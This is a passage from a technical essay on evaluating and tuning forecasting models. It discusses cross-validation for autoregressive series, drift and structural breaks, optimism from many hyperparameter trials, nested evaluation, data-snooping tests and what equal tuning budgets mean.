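*A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) gives the theoretical case for the exception mentioned earlier, that shuffling is valid for purely autoregressive models with uncorrelated errors. Each training example is a row of past values and the value that came next. If the past values in a row contain everything that helps to predict the next one, the remaining error is a random shock. The shocks in neighbouring rows don't help to predict it, so holding out a random row is much like holding out a row of independent data.

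The team supported this with simulations on stationary series of 200 values. K-fold estimated the error more accurately than a single holdout as long as the model was correctly specified. Cerqueira and colleagues object that these simulations compare an average over several folds with an estimate from a single stretch of data. When they repeated the simulations with more schemes, growing and sliding blocks beat K-fold on one of the three kinds of series and did worst on another.

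Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, disputes the theory itself. Write $\mu_i$ for the predictable part of the value $y_i$, $\varepsilon_i$ for the shock, and $\tilde\mu_{-i}$ for the prediction of a model fitted without row $i$. With $T$ rows, the cross-validated squared error is

$$\frac1T\sum_i(y_i-\tilde\mu_{-i})^2=\frac1T\sum_i\varepsilon_i^2+\frac2T\sum_i\mu_i\varepsilon_i-\frac2T\sum_i\tilde\mu_{-i}\varepsilon_i+\frac1T\sum_i(\mu_i-\tilde\mu_{-i})^2$$

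The last term measures how far the model is from the truth, and only this term should affect the ranking. The term in $\varepsilon_i^2$ is the same for every candidate, and the term in $\mu_i\varepsilon_i$ averages out to zero. The term in $\tilde\mu_{-i}\varepsilon_i$ averages out only if the prediction is unrelated to the shock, but in a time series the two are generally related. For example, a surprise in demand at noon is part of the noon value, which is an input in the row for one o'clock, and the forecaster uses that row to fit the model. The fitted weights therefore depend slightly on a shock that should not have influenced them.

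This bias can differ between candidates and so change which one is chosen, but it disappears as the series gets longer. It is also zero for the last value in the series, because no later rows exist, and for one-step rolling-origin forecasts, because each model trains only on data from before its target. Lusompa proves that the bias exists but does not measure it. K-fold's small losses in the experiment with 50 candidates suggest that the bias rarely matters much on series with hundreds of values.

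### What breaks the K-fold argument

A lookback that is too short leaves a pattern in the errors. If the grid operator's model takes only the last 24 hours as input, that input doesn't show whether the next day is a Saturday or a weekday, so the model's errors on a Saturday will mostly have the same sign. Shuffling might hold out two o'clock on a Saturday and leave one o'clock and three o'clock in the training data. A flexible model can then learn the Saturday error from rows that closely resemble the held-out row, and its validation error will be too low. Since this happens mainly to candidates with short lookbacks, the bias favours the settings the search should reject.

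In *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, Caceres and Hyndman document an R function that runs k-fold cross-validation and then applies the Ljung-Box test for correlation among the model's errors. They advise against using the cross-validated error if the test finds any correlation.

The argument fails for forecasts several steps ahead, even if the lookback is long enough. A 24-hour-ahead forecast misses all 24 hourly shocks between its origin and its target, and the 24-hour-ahead forecast for the following hour misses 23 of the same shocks, so their errors are correlated. Hansen (2010), in *Multi-Step Forecast Model Selection*, showed that leave-one-out cross-validation is therefore biased towards models with too many parameters. The remedy is to also leave out every observation less than $h$ steps from the one being predicted, where $h$ is the forecast horizon. In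 Hansen's simulations with 50 observations, this led to clearly better forecasts at long horizons when the series was strongly autocorrelated.

Leaving out training examples close to the scored ones is practical only without shuffling. The grid operator has 13,825 examples before the test period, so ten-fold cross-validation would score about 1,380 at a time and train on the other 12,440 or so. To keep the scored hours out of the training targets, the operator must drop every training example within 23 positions of a scored one. This removes at most 46 examples with blocked K-fold, but it would leave only about 100 with shuffled groups, because almost every training example would be that close to a scored one.

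### What drift does to each scheme

Blocked K-fold still trains on data from after the scored stretch, which is a problem if the series changes over time. Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, a study from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, measured how much this matters by simulating autoregressive series of 10,000 values that changed slowly in a controlled way. Schnaubelt estimated each model's error on the first 80 percent and compared the estimate with the actual error on the last 20 percent, repeating this 1,000 times for each kind of change. The results for linear regression are below, as the mean squared gap between the estimated and actual error (times 100, with error measured as the share of variance the model fails to explain):

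| Kind of series | Single holdout (last 30%) | K-fold | Blocked K-fold | Growing blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.046 | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.035 |
| Average level jumps | 1.64 | 2.60 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| Dependence on the past weakens by 10% | 0.088 | 0.190 | 0.167 | 0.094 |
| Dependence on the past rises and falls in cycles | 0.428 | 0.277 | 0.265 | 0.301 |

K-fold was best on the unchanging series and worst on the two with lasting changes. Cycles barely harmed it, because past conditions recur.

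An approximation explains the pattern. Suppose the series follows a one-lag autoregression whose coefficient is $\varphi_t$ in the middle of the training data and $\varphi_v$ at validation, and that there are $n$ training values. Leaving out a small term for curvature, the share of variance that the model explains is about

$$R^2\approx\varphi_v^2-(\varphi_v-\varphi_t)^2-\frac{1-\varphi_t^2}{n}$$

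The squared difference is the error due to drift, and the last term is the error due to limited data. If the coefficient falls from 0.6 to 0.5, drift adds 0.01 however long the series is. Limited data adds $0.64/n$, which is also 0.01 at 64 training values but only 0.00064 at 1,000. Training on as much data as possible, as K-fold does, is therefore worthwhile on a short series, but on a long one it matters more to keep the time gap between training and scoring the same as in real use.

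Schnaubelt's simulations support this. When the coefficients declined steadily, most schemes did about equally well up to a total decline of about 6 percent. Between 6 and 18 percent, the rolling-origin schemes were closest to the truth, and above 18 percent, scoring only the last tenth of the data was best. But with a decline of 10 percent and fewer than 2,000 values, blocked K-fold still did best.

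All of this concerns estimation rather than selection. Schnaubelt argues that selection depends mainly on the variance of the estimates, but some of that variance is luck that all candidates share. A second experiment in the study, on share prices, gives more direct evidence because it reports the bias separately for three kinds of model. Each model predicted which of 250 S&P 500 companies would beat that day's median return. K-fold understated the error rate by 0.50 percentage points for logistic regression, 0.43 for a small neural network and 0.89 for a random forest. A rolling-origin scheme understated it by 0.17 to 0.19 points for all three.

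Using K-fold to choose among these models would therefore favour the random forest by about 0.4 points. That is about a tenth of such models' advantage over guessing, since they are typically right about 54 percent of the time. A likely cause is that a forest can memorise training examples, and shuffling leaves near-copies of the scored examples in the training data. For comparisons between model families, this bias outweighs K-fold's good record among the 50 candidates.

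The neural networks in these experiments were tiny, with 10 or 15 units in the first hidden layer. Most of the models trained on one series at a time, although the share-price models trained on all 250 companies together. Large networks' results vary more from one training run to the next, a difficulty that the experiments barely cover.

### Deleting values instead of cutting the series

Rolling-origin validation gives noisy results on short series because there are few forecasts to average. *Selecting Time-Series Hyperparameters with the Artificial Jackknife* (Pellegrino, 2020) proposes repeating the validation on many altered copies of the series. In each copy, the forecaster marks a random tenth or so of the values as missing, leaves the rest in place and runs an ordinary rolling-origin evaluation. The score for a setting is its average error across the copies. A simpler version, the block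 jackknife, deletes one continuous stretch at a time, but this allows far fewer distinct copies. A series of 100 time points has only 91 stretches of ten, compared with trillions of ways to choose ten scattered points.

Pellegrino compared three validation methods on simulated pairs of series in which each value depended only on the previous time point. The candidates ranged from one to six lags, so the correct choice was one. An error score based on the squared distance from the true number of lags was 0.98 for ordinary rolling-origin validation, 0.54 for the block jackknife and 0.20 for the artificial jackknife. With 200 time points the order was the same, although all three scores were oddly worse.

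The true lag in this test was the smallest candidate, so any scheme that favours short lookbacks would have done well. Deleting values may favour them, because it leaves less data for fitting the longer models. A simulation with a true lag of three or four would have been more convincing. Pellegrino also used the method on weekly exchange rates, where the squared difference between estimated and actual future error was 7 to 11 percent smaller than with ordinary rolling-origin validation.

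The method works only for models that can handle missing inputs, and Pellegrino's theory assumes that the relationship between past and future values stays the same. Pellegrino capped the simulations at 1,000 patterns of missing values per setting. Running that many is practical for a small linear model but not for a transformer.

### Information criteria

Information criteria avoid validation data altogether. The best known is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

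$$\text{AIC}=\ln\hat\sigma^2+\frac{2k}{n}$$

Here $\hat\sigma^2$ is the mean squared error on the training data, $k$ the number of parameters and $n$ the number of observations. The forecaster fits each candidate once and keeps the one with the lowest value. If a longer lookback adds 24 parameters and there are 1,000 observations, the penalty rises by 0.048, so the longer window is chosen only if it reduces the training error by more than about 4.7 percent.

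AIC's penalty is right for forecasts one step ahead with errors of constant variance. At longer horizons it is too small, again because neighbouring forecasts miss the same shocks. In a simple case where the errors overlap evenly and each input has a correlation of $\rho$ with its own previous value, Hansen shows that $k$ should be replaced by

$$B=k\left(1+2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\rho^{\,j}\left(1-\frac{j}{h}\right)\right)$$

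When $\rho$ is 0.9, the correct penalty is about 3.5 times the usual one at four steps ahead and 12 times at 24 steps. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the ratio approaches $h$. A grid operator who used plain AIC to choose a lookback for day-ahead forecasts would tend to pick one that is too long.

Econometricians have also asked which approach would find the best model if data were unlimited. Inoue and Kilian, in *On the Selection of Forecasting Models*, proved that for stationary series, under suitable conditions, information criteria find the best approximating model among the candidates, while selection by rolling forecasts does not if each model trains on a fixed fraction of the data. Inoue, Rossi and Jin, in *Consistent Model Selection*, showed that selection by rolling forecasts succeeds if the training window grows more slowly than the series, even when the parameters change over time. With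 a relatively short training window, superfluous parameters harm the forecasts more, and there are more forecasts in which to detect the harm. Their result is for nested models, where the smaller model is a special case of the larger one, such as a model with one lag and a model with three.

Information criteria are of little use for comparing model families because they need a meaningful count of parameters, which random forests and neural networks trained with early stopping do not have.

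### After a structural break

A structural break is a lasting change in how a series behaves, such as a fall in demand after a large factory closes. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that keeping some data from before the break can give better forecasts than discarding all of it. The older data bias the model towards the old conditions but make its estimates less noisy.

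Suppose a model estimates only the average level of a series, the values vary around that level with a standard deviation of 10, and there are 20 observations since the break. The average of those 20 has an expected squared error of $100/20=5$. If the level shifted by 2 at the break, adding the last 30 observations from before it reduces the expected squared error to 3.44, the sum of a squared bias of $(30\times 2/50)^2=1.44$ and a variance of $100/50=2$. If the level shifted by 5, adding them raises the error to 11.

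Forecasters rarely know the size of a break, or even its date. They can treat the start date of the training data as another hyperparameter and choose it by validation on the most recent data. They can also avoid choosing a single start date by averaging the forecasts of models trained from several.

Breaks also affect the choice of hyperparameters, because most of the validation origins may come from before the break. In the invented example with four origins, a lookback of 48 steps was best at the first three and 12 was best at the fourth. Suppose a factory closed just before the fourth origin and every later origin gives the same errors as the fourth. The lookback with the lowest mean error is 24 after one new origin and becomes 12 only after five. If the origins are 92 days apart, the fifth new origin comes more than a year after the first. Until then, validation selects a setting that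 is no longer the best. Using only the origins since the break would avoid the delay, but at first the choice would depend on a single forecast.

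## What happens to the score when many settings are tried?

The lowest validation error found in a search is usually an underestimate of the chosen model's error on new data. A setting can win because it forecasts well or because it happens to suit the validation data, and the winner has usually been luckier than the average setting.

Take the extreme case where $N$ settings are equally good. They all have the true error $\mu$, and each validation error is $\mu+sZ_i$, where the $Z_i$ are independent standard normal draws and $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The lowest validation error is then $\mu+s\min_i Z_i$. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the expected minimum of $N$ draws is minus their expected maximum, $m_N$, so

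$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_i(\mu+sZ_i)\Big]=\mu-s\,m_N,\qquad m_N=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,N\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz$$

Here $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the normal density and distribution function. The integral averages $z$ over the cases where one of the $N$ draws lands at $z$ and the other $N-1$ fall below it. *VST* (2026), a paper on automated trading research, uses a handy approximation, with $\gamma\approx0.577$:

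$$m_N\approx(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac1N\right)+\gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac1{Ne}\right)$$

It gives 1.57 for 10 settings and 2.53 for 100, both slightly too high. With a true error of 0.400 and $s=0.005$, the exact values are:

| Settings tried | Expected maximum $m_N$ | Expected best validation error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.392 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.387 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.384 |

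The optimism in the best score grows slowly with the number of trials $N$, roughly as $\sqrt{\ln N}$, as *MadEvolve* (2026) notes for trading strategies, but it is enough to mislead a comparison. If two equally good methods get 100 and 10 trials, the best validation error will be about 1.2 percent lower on average for the method with 100. That method will also have the lowest error 91 percent of the time, because all 110 scores come from the same distribution.

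In practice, some settings are better than others. Suppose their true errors also vary normally, with standard deviation $\tau$. On average, a share $\tau^2/(\tau^2+s^2)$ of the apparent advantage of the setting with the lowest validation error is then real. If $\tau$ and $s$ are both 0.005, the setting chosen from 100 has an expected validation error of 0.382 and an expected true error of 0.391. With 10 settings, the expected true error would be 0.395, so the longer search lowers the true error, but only by half as much as it lowers the validation error.

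An untouched test set would, on average, give the chosen setting's true error of 0.391. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) shows how to use one by freezing the hyperparameters after validation and refitting only the parameters at each test date. But a test set does not improve the choice. The best of the 100 settings had a true error of about 0.387, and the forecaster chose a worse one.

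### Correlated settings and overlapping forecasts

Validation errors are rarely independent across settings. Lookbacks of 167 and 168 hours give almost the same forecasts, so noise tends to raise or lower both errors together. If the noise in every pair of settings has correlation $\rho$, the expected optimism falls to $s\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_N$. With $\rho=0.9$, the best of 100 settings has an expected validation error of 0.396, compared with 0.387 if the settings were independent. This is about the error expected from the best of three independent settings. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) therefore estimates an effective number of independent trials from the correlations among the settings searched. *VST* treats its 852 candidate portfolios as independent, so it describes its estimate of the best score due to luck as an upper bound.

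Overlapping forecasts increase the optimism by increasing $s$. The grid operator's 1,729 validation forecasts cover only 73 days. Suppose the errors of single forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.1. Treating all 1,729 as independent gives $s=0.1/\sqrt{1729}=0.0024$, while counting one forecast per day gives $s=0.1/\sqrt{73}=0.0117$. This raises the expected optimism for the best of 100 independent settings from 0.006 to 0.029. Even 0.0117 may be too small, since a hot week affects the errors on several days in a row.

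With many trials and a short scoring period, luck alone can produce better scores than any real method. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a study of market forecasting, logged 545 trials and had 139 test days. It measured success by daily Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns. The best of 545 independent strategies with no skill would be expected to score 0.26, far more than any strategy in the study achieved. Most of the logged trials were not trading strategies and many were probably correlated, so 0.26 is a stricter threshold than necessary.

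### When a better score means a worse model

A longer search can make the chosen model worse as well as inflate its score. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tuned a classifier on 1,000 simulated datasets of 64 examples each. The average validation error fell throughout the search, but the average true error fell for 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, because the later steps fitted peculiarities of each sample.

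They then compared two versions of the classifier on 13 standard datasets. The simple version has two hyperparameters, one of which sets its sensitivity to all the inputs. The flexible version has a separate sensitivity for each input, so it can do everything the simple one can. On eight of the 13 datasets, the flexible version had a lower validation error but a higher test error than the simple one. The worst case was a heart-disease dataset with 170 training examples, where the flexible version had 14 hyperparameters. Its validation error (a sum of squared errors) was 37.0, against 42.6 for the simple version, but it misclassified 22.8 percent of test examples, against 16.7 percent.

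Cawley and Talbot also measured the bias that arises when researchers tune once on all the data and then cross-validate with the settings fixed, as some do. Compared with tuning afresh inside every fold, this made the simple classifier look better on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. Such errors can make one method falsely appear best. With proper tuning, three classifiers were statistically indistinguishable, but when only one of them was evaluated with a popular shortcut, which fixes the hyperparameters at their medians from five training sets, it appeared significantly better than the other two.

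Those datasets were small. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, examined seven large collections of published tuning runs, though not on forecasting problems. They distinguish an optimistic score from overtuning, in which the search replaces its leading setting with one that is truly worse. Among runs in which tuning had noticeably helped at some point, about 60 percent showed no overtuning. In about 10 percent, the final setting was worse than the one the search started from.

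In the collection they analysed most closely, longer searches raised the odds of overtuning, but the effect levelled off. Going from 500 examples to 5,000 cut the odds by nearly half, and replacing a single holdout with repeated cross-validation cut them by more than a third. Long-horizon forecasting benchmarks have many examples but mostly use a single holdout. Their examples also overlap, which probably reduces the benefit of having so many.

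### Nested evaluation

A single test period gives an honest score, but only for one stretch of time. Nested evaluation repeats the whole exercise, search included, at several dates:

1. Choose several outer origins, each late enough to leave room for a search before it.
2. At the first outer origin, hide all later data.
3. Choose inner origins whose forecast periods end by the outer origin, and use them to select a setting.
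4. Refit the selected setting on all data up to the outer origin, forecast the next stretch and record the error.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at every other outer origin, with a fresh search each time.
6. Average the outer errors.
7. Run the search once more on all the data to get the model for actual use.

The invented table of three lookbacks and four origins can serve as an example if each forecast period ends before the next origin. Origins 2, 3 and 4 each serve as an outer origin, with all earlier origins as inner origins. The search picks a lookback of 48 every time, and its outer errors are 9, 9 and 20, an average of 12.67. An operator who had tuned before each of these forecasts would have got the same average. The ordinary search picked a lookback of 24, and its reported error was 11, or 11.67 over the same three origins.

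With $K$ outer origins, $L$ inner origins and $N$ settings, the evaluation takes $K(LN+1)$ fits. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) gives the same count, $K\cdot L\cdot N$, for the inner searches alone. Three outer origins, four inner origins and 20 settings need 243 fits, plus 81 for the final model. An ordinary search needs only the 81. Time series can require far fewer new fits. In the invented example, every fit was already in the table, because the list of settings was fixed and each outer origin later became an inner origin. A search that picks new settings based on earlier results has to start again at each outer origin.

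*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) stresses that the average outer error describes the tuning procedure, not any one setting. The outer rounds may well select different lookbacks. If the forecaster then adopts the lookback with the lowest outer error and reports that error, the estimate is again too optimistic. The same happens when choosing among methods, because the scores are noisy and the lowest of 24 nested scores is likely to be low partly by chance. Nesting also does not help if the data are unrepresentative, for instance if every outer origin precedes a structural break.

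Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque (2026), in *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting*, tested nested estimates on 11 collections of series. They tuned ten kinds of neural network with 20 random trials each, then compared the estimates with the error on later data. When the later data came from series used in training, the standard split by date gave estimates that were too low in 31 percent of cases, so they were more often too high. The estimates were still off by 0.092 on average, which is large compared with the average error of 0.849 for the networks they selected (both in a version of MASE). Choosing a network by these estimates added only 0.012 to the error compared with the best choice. All the estimates in the study were nested, so it does not show how much optimism the outer loop removed.

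### Choosing settings on the test data

A researcher who tries several settings on the test data and reports the best result is using the test data as validation data. The reported score therefore has the full optimistic bias derived above.

*Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need* reports that choosing settings on test data is common in long-horizon forecasting, and it measured the effect. It compared a simple network with two more elaborate models, DUET and iTransformer, on seven datasets at four horizons, choosing among only four or five lookbacks. Choosing the lookback on validation data instead of test data raised the test error by an average of 1.7 percent for the simple network, 3.3 percent for DUET and 3.0 percent for iTransformer. It also raised the simple network's wins from 19 of the 28 comparisons to 24, so choosing on test data had hidden part of that network's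 lead.

Only part of that rise is lost luck. In one case, iTransformer's error rose from 0.516 to 0.733, which suggests that validation picked a lookback unsuitable for the test period. But someone using the model in practice would have made the same mistake, so the added error belongs in the score.

Researchers can also overuse a test set collectively, even if each of them is careful. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, 2026) describes how researchers in long-horizon forecasting compete on the same public datasets at the same horizons. Suppose 50 teams each propose a model exactly as good as the current best, with a true error of 0.400, and each tunes it on validation data only. If the noise in their test scores is independent with a standard deviation of 0.005, the lowest score will be about 0.389, and that team will probably report a new best result.

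The real effect may be smaller, since the scores of similar models share most of their chance error. Schneider and colleagues cite a study of Kaggle, a site that hosts prediction competitions, which found little overfitting even though competitors had scored their models on the same test data many times. This is reassuring about test reuse in general, but less so for forecasting benchmarks that score every model on one short stretch of history.

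*Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) describes a remedy called the Ladder, a leaderboard that reveals only improvements above a certain size, so that competitors learn little from small lucky gains. The Ladder requires an organiser who keeps the test data secret. For public datasets, the practical alternative is to score existing models on data recorded after the models were published.

### Tests that allow for the search

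Statistical tests can also take the number of models tried into account. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, tests the hypothesis that even the best of the models tried is no better than a benchmark. Let $\bar d_k$ be the average amount by which model $k$'s error was below the benchmark's over $n$ forecasts. The test statistic is the largest of these averages, scaled by $\sqrt n$. To find out how large it could get by luck, White draws many random resamples of the forecast dates, in blocks so that neighbouring dates stay together, and recomputes each average as $\bar d_k^{*}$:

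$$V=\max_k\sqrt n\,\bar d_k,\qquad V^{*}=\max_k\sqrt n\,(\bar d_k^{*}-\bar d_k)$$

Subtracting $\bar d_k$ removes each model's apparent advantage and leaves only the noise. The p-value is the share of resamples in which $V^{*}$ exceeds $V$. Each resample uses the same dates for every model, so the method accounts for correlation between models without estimating an effective number of trials.

White applied this to daily returns on the S&P 500 share index, comparing 3,654 linear models with a constant forecast. Each model used three of 29 indicators popular with traders. Over 758 days, the best model had slightly lower error than the constant forecast. Tested as if it were the only model tried, it had a p-value of 0.107, which some would call borderline. Allowing for the search raised the p-value to 0.367, so there was no good evidence that the model could forecast returns.

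The p-value is calculated as if every model were exactly as good as the benchmark. Adding many poor models can therefore hide a good one, because they add noise to $V^{*}$ without raising $V$. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) summarises how Peter Hansen's 2005 test for superior predictive ability reduces this problem by adjusting the assumed performance of the models. Where there is no natural benchmark, *The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) gives a procedure for finding a set of models that contains the best one with a chosen level of confidence. The set is large if the data cannot separate the models.

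Both White's test and Hansen's need the forecast errors of every model whose score on those data influenced the choice, including abandoned ones. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) bases its own correction on an automatic log of every trial, so the count does not depend on the researchers' memory. White showed that separate teams could continue one another's searches by passing on a few summary numbers and the random seed, but they would have to agree on this in advance. If each method was tuned on validation data and scored once on fresh test data, the correction only has to cover the methods, not all their settings.

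No such test makes up for a badly tuned benchmark. If the benchmark ran at its default settings, a p-value of 0.01 is good evidence only that the new method beats those defaults.

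## What would equal tuning effort mean?

A researcher who wants to avoid a badly tuned benchmark can give every method the same tuning budget, meaning the effort allowed for choosing its hyperparameters. But effort has several units, and equality in one usually means inequality in the others. Suppose the grid operator compares a linear model, which trains in one minute and has two hyperparameters, with a transformer, which trains in an hour and has six. Here are six ways to treat them equally:

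| Rule | Linear model | Transformer | Tends to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of trials | 40 trials in 40 minutes | 40 trials in 40 hours | Slow methods |
| Same computing time | 2,400 trials in 40 hours | 40 trials in 40 hours | Fast methods |
| Same number of tuned hyperparameters (two, with three values each) | 9 trials in 9 minutes | 9 trials in 9 hours | Methods with few hyperparameters that matter |
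| Same grid resolution (three values for every hyperparameter) | 9 trials in 9 minutes | 729 trials in 30 days | Methods with many hyperparameters |
| Same human effort | One day of an expert's work | One day of an expert's work | Methods the expert knows well |
| Everyone at defaults | 1 run | 1 run | Methods whose defaults happen to suit the data |

### Trials, hours and grids

Equal computing time gives the linear model 60 times as many trials, but many of these would add little. With 2,400 trials, the operator could try every combination of about 49 values for each of the two hyperparameters, and neighbouring values would give almost the same forecasts.

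The number of trials is easy to report, but what counts as a trial can vary. *TACTiS* (2022), which introduced a transformer for forecasting, tried 50 random settings of every model it compared, to make the comparison as fair as possible. It trained each setting five times, rejected any setting with a failed run, and kept the one whose worst run was best. Fifty settings meant 250 training runs per model and dataset. The length of each run matters too. *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (2026) fixed the maximum training length in advance, because searches over it tend to select the longest allowed.

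*DeepOBS* (2019), a benchmark suite for the algorithms that train neural networks, calls for the same computing budget when methods have different numbers of hyperparameters. Computing time reflects what a user pays, but it also depends on the hardware and the quality of the code. The choice between counting trials and counting time can matter little when the methods are similar. Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, counted trials and found that their conclusions also held when they counted time. They were comparing ways to train the same networks, so each trial probably took a similar amount of time. In a comparison of a linear model with a transformer, counting trials and counting time can lead to opposite conclusions.

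Equal grids are common in forecasting. *Hopformer* gives every neural network it trains the same grid, a list of lookbacks combined with two learning rates, and leaves the architecture fixed. This keeps the search small, whereas a grid over all hyperparameters grows exponentially with their number (*Review of automated time series forecasting pipelines*, 2022). But if a model's accuracy depends mainly on its width or dropout, those stay at whatever values the researchers chose.

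Running every method at its default settings avoids the search but can still leave the methods unequally tuned. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) studied optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's parameters during training. Many papers had reported that new optimizers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard optimizer, AdamW. Several of those papers ran AdamW with a learning rate taken from a well-known recipe. For a small model, tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. When Wen and colleagues tuned all the optimizers carefully, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the advantage shrank to 1.1 times for their largest models.

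### What random search can promise

Random search draws each setting at random from the allowed ranges. Call a setting good if it is in the best share $\alpha$ of everything the search could draw. One trial misses the good settings with probability $1-\alpha$, and $n$ independent trials all miss them with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

$$P=1-(1-\alpha)^n$$

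The chance that at least one random trial lands in the best 5 percent of settings is 64 percent with 20 trials, 87 percent with 40 and 95 percent with 59. Nishihara, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2015), in *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits*, call the last result the "rule of 59". They also give the distribution of the best trial's rank. On average, the best of $n$ trials ranks in the top $1/(n+1)$ of the search space, which is the top 2.4 percent for 40 trials and the top 0.04 percent for 2,400.

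The number of hyperparameters does not appear in the formula, so 40 trials are as likely to find a top-5-percent setting for the transformer as for the linear model. But a top-5-percent setting may be good enough for one model and not for the other. Suppose a model forecasts well only if every hyperparameter lies in the best third of its range. Then one in 9 of the linear model's settings is good enough, but only one in 729 of the transformer's. Forty random trials will find one with a probability of 99 percent for the linear model and 5 percent for the transformer. If only two of the transformer's six hyperparameters matter, its probability rises to 99 percent. Random search also does better than a grid in this case, because a 729-run grid tests just three values of each important hyperparameter, while 40 random trials test 40.

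What counts as "top" also depends on the chosen search space, and Nishihara and colleagues warn that even the scale matters. If a search draws a learning rate uniformly between 0.0001 and 0.1, 90 percent of the draws exceed 0.01 and fewer than 1 percent are below 0.001, so forty trials have only a 30 percent chance of including any value below 0.001. If the search draws the logarithm uniformly, a third of the draws fall below 0.001. The rule of 59 holds for both searches, but if the model needs a small learning rate, only the logarithmic search is likely to find a suitable value.

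The formula shows that a very small budget guarantees little. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) allowed five trials for each combination of architecture, asset category and horizon. The stated reasons are that fairness was put before peak performance and that long searches can fit passing market conditions. The evidence on overtuning gives some support to the second reason. However, the paper's claim that its protocol makes the remaining differences reflect the architectures themselves does not follow. If 20 percent of model A's settings are good and 5 percent of model B's are, five random trials find a good one 67 percent of the time for A and 23 percent for B. The paper also reports that its rankings were stable across horizons, but a poorly tuned model can do poorly at every horizon.

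### The search space can change the ranking

The clearest evidence that the search space matters comes from comparisons of optimizers. In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) repeated experiments from two earlier studies that had tuned little more than the learning rate. One had found that two popular optimizers, Adam and RMSProp, produced worse image classifiers than two simpler ones. Choi and colleagues reproduced this result with the original search, but when they also tuned the momentum (how much each update depends on earlier ones) and a constant called $\epsilon$, all four optimizers reached nearly the same test error. In experiments based on the other study, *DeepOBS*, Adam did worse than simpler optimizers with a narrow search but better than them with a wider one.

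With a very large $\epsilon$, Adam behaves almost exactly like the simpler momentum method, so a fully tuned Adam cannot be worse. Most researchers left $\epsilon$ at a tiny default, which ruled those settings out. Across four tasks, the best values of $\epsilon$ spanned ten orders of magnitude. Choi and colleagues therefore treat Adam with a fixed $\epsilon$ and Adam with a tuned one as two different optimizers. The argument does not extend to methods that cannot approximate each other, such as a random forest and a transformer. Choi and colleagues found no consistent winner among optimizers that cannot approximate each other.

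Teja S and colleagues objected that this described a user with an almost unlimited budget, because Choi and colleagues had chosen the ranges separately for each dataset after preliminary experiments. Choi and colleagues had noted that fewer than 20 trials were often enough once they had settled on the final ranges, which suggests that much of the tuning was in choosing those ranges. Teja S and colleagues instead used one set of ranges for all nine of their tasks and counted those ranges as part of the optimizer. With budgets of up to 16 trials, tuning only Adam's learning rate gave better average results on the classification tasks than tuning all four of its hyperparameters. With more trials, tuning all four did better on some tasks but was less reliable. Their ranges also relied on prior knowledge, since they came from a wide search on the benchmark's own tasks that did not count towards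 the budget.

Two reasonable search spaces for the same method can give different results. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, tuned AdamW over a narrow space and over a broad one that contained it. With 20 trials, the narrow space gave better typical results on all eight tasks. On one image-recognition task, the error was 22.0 percent with the narrow space and 23.6 percent with the broad one. Only about a tenth of random draws from the broad space fall inside the narrow ranges for both learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), so a 20-trial search makes about two such draws. With enough trials, the broad space could not have been worse. A researcher could therefore weaken a baseline without noticing by giving it ranges too wide for the number of trials.

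Knowing where to search can help more than running extra trials. *Using a thousand optimization tasks to learn hyperparameter search strategies* (2020) used good settings from some tasks to narrow the search ranges for others, and could discard more than 90 percent of the space. Suppose good settings make up 0.5 percent of a space, and narrowing it removes nine tenths of the space but none of the good settings. Their share would rise to 5 percent, and the chance of finding one in 40 trials would rise from 18 to 87 percent.

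Giving every method the same search space is not enough to make tuning fair. *CombinationTS* (2026), a study of forecasting models, uses the same lookbacks (96, 192, 336 and 512) for every model "to guarantee fairness". But hyperparameters with the same name can need very different values in different methods. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so a range that stopped at 0.2 would include the best value only for AdamW.

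*Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (2021) uses the term "hyperparameter deception" for cases where one search shows that method J beats method K and another shows the opposite. It proposes drawing only conclusions that no search within a stated computing budget could reverse. Such a conclusion could still be false. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) makes a more modest case for publishing search spaces. Researchers still choose the ranges, but publishing them shows readers which settings the researchers considered relevant and allows critics to extend them.

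### Effort that nobody counts

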